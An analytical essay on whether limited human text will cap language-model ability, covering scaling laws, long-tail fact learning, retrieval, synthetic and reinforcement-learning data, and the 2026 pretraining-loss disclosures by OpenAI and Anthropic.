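Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* that the logarithm of accuracy on several popular tests follows a simple power law in the training budget, provided the ratio of training tokens to parameters stays fixed. Under such a law, multiplying the budget by a certain factor halves the logarithm, which means taking the square root of the accuracy. Each time the budget is multiplied by the same factor, a model that starts at 10% would rise to 32%, then 56%, 75% and 87%. The gains grow at first and shrink only as the score approaches 100%.

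This shows that returns in ability can increase for a while even as returns in loss diminish, but not that they always do. A fall in loss could also come from better guesses about spelling or formatting, which would be of little use to most users.

### How often a model needs to see a fact

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) measured the relation between data and ability more directly for rare facts, using models whose training data were public. For a question such as where the poet Dante was born, they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000, a gain of about ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in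 documents.

Common facts might be easier, so Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model after deleting some of the relevant documents. Its accuracy on the affected questions fell, which suggests that the documents themselves mattered. Larger models were more accurate on rare facts, but the researchers estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on the rarest facts through size alone.

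Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in models that connect images with text. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, they compared 34 models on about 4,000 concepts, such as particular animals and objects, and counted how often each concept appeared in the training data. Each tenfold increase in a concept's examples came with roughly the same gain in performance, so steady gains took exponentially more data. The pattern persisted when they controlled for how closely the test images resembled the training images.

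Both studies support the pessimistic argument, but they describe models from 2024 or earlier, and counting examples doesn't measure how useful each one is. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small models on biographies of invented people and then asked questions about them. When each biography appeared in only one wording, the models could reproduce the text but correctly answered only about 10% of questions about people who weren't in the question-and-answer training. When the training data included several rewordings of each biography, with the sentences in different orders, accuracy rose above 90%, even though the number of facts was the same. A fact mentioned in many documents usually appears in many wordings, so some of the benefit that Kandpal and colleagues measured may come from variety rather than repetition.

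### What a model can work out or look up

Some facts, such as where Dante was born, have to be learned individually because they can't be worked out from other facts about poets. Arithmetic doesn't require learning every answer. There are about eight billion ways to add two five-digit numbers, but a child who knows the single-digit sums and how to carry can do any of them. If a model can combine what it has learned, the data it needs depends on the number of parts, which is far smaller than the number of combinations.

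Combining known parts reduces the need for data, which undermines the claim that competence requires similar examples of every case, but only where the parts determine the answer. Suppose a medical textbook describes 10,000 diseases. These form about 50 million pairs, most of which nobody has written about. A doctor can often treat a patient with two unrelated diseases by combining the standard treatments. But two drugs that are safe separately can be dangerous together, and the danger may be unknown until someone observes it. Models also still need suitable training before they can combine skills reliably, as the experiments with chains of text operations showed.

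Looking things up helps with arbitrary facts that a model can't work out by combining what it already knows. A model with a search engine needs to find only one document that contains the fact, rather than train on hundreds. It must then extract the answer from the document, but ordinary text contains plenty of examples of that skill. When Kandpal and colleagues supplied relevant passages along with the questions, accuracy depended much less on how often the facts appeared in the training data.

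Web search can raise accuracy substantially. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI chose because its models often got them wrong, GPT-4o answered 38% correctly from memory. In March 2025, OpenAI reported 90% for a version that could search the web. At ten points per tenfold increase in training text, the same gain would have required more than 100,000 times as much text.

Search finds only knowledge that somebody has written down where the model can reach it. It helps less with an experienced nurse's sense that a patient is about to deteriorate, which the nurse may never have put into words. A model also needs enough background knowledge to determine when to search, choose sensible terms and identify unreliable pages. If the name of a rare disease never appeared in its training data, searching for a list of symptoms may not lead it to the right article.

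### How much human text is left

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It projected that developers would train on datasets of this size between 2026 and 2032 if then-current trends continued. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens in 2022, and Meta's Llama 3 on about 15 trillion in 2024.

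Going from 15 trillion to 300 trillion tokens would multiply the data by 20. According to the scaling law, this would cut the data term by 57% with the original exponent or 67% with the later one. That's a substantial improvement, but no further twentyfold increase would be available.

The estimate already allows for training on the same text more than once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that training for up to four passes over a dataset lowers the loss almost as much as training on the same amount of new text. Further passes help less and less, and eventually not at all.

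Developers can also get more out of the text they have. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, collected a public training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on different combinations of the two. Switching from the oldest recipe to the newest cut the computation needed to reach the same test scores by a factor of 3.7, while switching from the oldest dataset to the newest cut it by a factor of 12. The newer datasets drew on broader collections of web pages and used better methods of extracting and filtering the text.

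D in the scaling law is a count of tokens, so a token of careful explanation counts the same as a token of advertising. In Patel and Han's experiment, the difference mattered more than six years of published improvements to the models. But their largest training runs were tiny by commercial standards, and they tested the models mostly on fairly easy multiple-choice questions. Better filtering may help less with obscure facts, because it can't add documents that nobody wrote and may discard some of the few that exist.

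People learn from much less text than language models do. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition for models trained on small datasets, estimate that a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by age 13. Llama 3 was trained on about 150,000 times that amount. The comparison is imperfect, because children also learn by seeing, touching and asking questions, and a language model learns far more facts than any child. But it does suggest that models need so much text because of how they are currently trained, not because general competence requires it.

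### Data that models generate

If human text runs short, a model can write more. The simplest way is to reword existing documents, which should help for the reason Allen-Zhu and Li identified. The forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* lists rewording among the techniques behind a recent open model and notes that it worked better than repetition for knowledge and mathematics. Moonshot used rewording for its 2025 model Kimi K2 and reported that, in a test on SimpleQA, training ten times on the original text gave about 24% accuracy, while training once on each of ten rewordings gave about 29%.

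Rewording makes a fact easier to learn, but it doesn't add facts. If a model writes freely instead of rewording existing text, rare topics are the most likely to disappear. If a topic appears in one document in 10,000, a model that imitates its training data perfectly has a 37% chance of never mentioning it in 10,000 new documents. A second model trained only on those documents then couldn't learn about it. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) observed this kind of loss in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that models avoid the collapse if developers keep the original data and add the generated text to it.

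A checker adds information that the model lacked, namely which of its attempts were right. AlphaGo Zero got this information from the rules of Go, which determined the winner of each game it played against itself. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI systems in general should learn mainly in this way, from the consequences of their own actions. They think human data is nearly exhausted as a source of further progress in mathematics, programming and science. Their main example is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by working with a proof assistant.

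Silver and Sutton want to extend this approach well beyond mathematics. A health assistant could learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, for example, and a teaching assistant from exam results. Such data would have no fixed limit and could contain things no person has written. If they are right, the finite stock of human text limits only one method of training, and machines could learn more by other methods.

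### Where feedback is slow

In Go and mathematics, producing more checked data takes only computing power. If checking an attempt takes one second, a thousand computers can check 86 million attempts a day. If a laboratory experiment takes three months, a thousand laboratories can complete 4,000 a year, and would need more than 21,000 years to complete 86 million. Laboratories also use up materials, and their measurements contain errors.

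Markets also give slow feedback, but for a different reason. Prices arrive every second, but a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a decision was good. Suppose an investment strategy beats the market by an average of two percentage points a year, and that this margin has a standard deviation of ten points from year to year. It would take about 100 years of results to distinguish the strategy from luck by the usual statistical standard. A computer also can't rerun those years to see how different choices would have turned out. And if the strategy works, other investors will copy it and the advantage will shrink.

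Quick feedback on how something affects people often measures the wrong thing. A student can rate a lesson as soon as it ends, but whether the lesson helped may not be clear until an exam months later or a job years later. A model trained on the ratings may learn to give enjoyable lessons that teach little. Waiting for the real outcome avoids this problem but produces much less data. Some experiments on people would also be unethical.

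Simulators can replace slow feedback if they are accurate enough. A physics-based weather model can generate storms that have never occurred, as Sun and colleagues suggested. Nobody has a simulator nearly that accurate for a national economy or a child's education, and a model trained in a poor simulator would learn the simulator's mistakes.

How hard it is to improve a model further therefore depends on the subject. A model may improve quickly at proofs while its knowledge of drug side effects grows only as fast as doctors report them. Skill in mathematics may help it interpret those reports, but it can't work out from mathematics what the next patient will experience.

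### The loss figures of 2026

Until late 2026, the leading companies rarely published the losses of their own models. That November, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gave pretraining losses for models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed collection of OpenAI's own code that the company kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics.

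Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to these losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They left out an internal OpenAI model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year up to February 2026, and then at a rate of 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

Under a scaling law with a fixed training method, progress would instead slow down. If computing power and data grow by the same factor every year, the part of the loss above the floor E shrinks by roughly the same percentage every year, so each year's fall is smaller than the last. If resources had been growing fourfold a year before 2026, a sevenfold speed-up with a fixed method would have required them to grow by a factor of at least 4^7, or about 16,000, a year afterwards.

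That is not believable, but the assumption of steady growth before 2026 may be wrong too. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, points out that pretraining loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after pretraining. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and computing power at once.

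OpenAI similarly attributes the speed-up mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. If this is right, progress was easier than the slow period suggests and cannot continue as quickly as the fast period suggests. From GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, the loss fell by 0.23 in roughly four years, or about 0.06 a year.

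On either account, pretraining had not reached its limit by late 2026, and Raschka (2026) reads the figures the same way in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. The scaling law still holds, but it describes what happens when a developer adds parameters and data to one method, and the developer can change the method. A better algorithm or better text lowers the whole curve, so successive models can improve at a steady or rising rate even though each follows a law of diminishing returns.

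Estimates of how fast methods improve are high but uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates implying that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also concludes that the requirement falls severalfold each year, possibly by a factor of ten or more, but warns that changing some statistical assumptions could shift certain estimates nearly tenfold. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 calculations each, far fewer than outsiders had assumed, which is consistent with rapid improvement.

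### What the figures leave open

Some doubts concern the measurement. OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort comparisons across that change. But GPT-4o came out in 2024, so the change can't easily explain a bend in 2026. The test collection is also small, and Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. As a partial check, Microsoft's model MAI-2 scored 0.819 on the same test with the same tokens, close to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so at least one other company has reached similar losses.

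The larger problem for general knowledge is that the test consists of code. Code is plentiful, follows strict rules and contains many patterns that a model can work out, and models can generate more of it and check whether it runs. Returns should diminish least under these conditions. A model could become much better at predicting OpenAI's code while learning hardly anything about minor poets or small-town by-laws. OpenAI notes that how well GPT-2 and GPT-3 predicted code was a poor guide to their general abilities, because of their training data.

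Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. In December, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in reply and compared OpenAI's losses with scores on an index that combines many tests. Faisal gives the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
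| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models predict text almost equally well but differ greatly in what they can do. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but is less capable. Kaplan concludes that loss indicates only the least a model can do. Anyone arguing that a limited supply of human text must limit ability therefore also has to account for reinforcement learning, where much of the data comes from the model's own attempts.

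According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broad capability indices show no break in trend where OpenAI's loss began to fall faster. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output. A model might predict text better than its predecessor but gain less from reasoning at length, and the two effects could partly cancel out in its scores.

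The recent pace also can't last indefinitely. Falling by 0.156 a year, a loss of 0.76 would reach zero in about five years, which would mean predicting every token of the code with certainty. The real floor must be higher, but OpenAI doesn't know where it is. The company expects loss to fall more slowly as models approach the floor, and each small improvement to correspond to a larger gain in intelligence. It also thinks AI could bring many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. Better pretraining would bring models closer to the floor sooner, but it would not show how much they could still learn about subjects the test doesn't cover.
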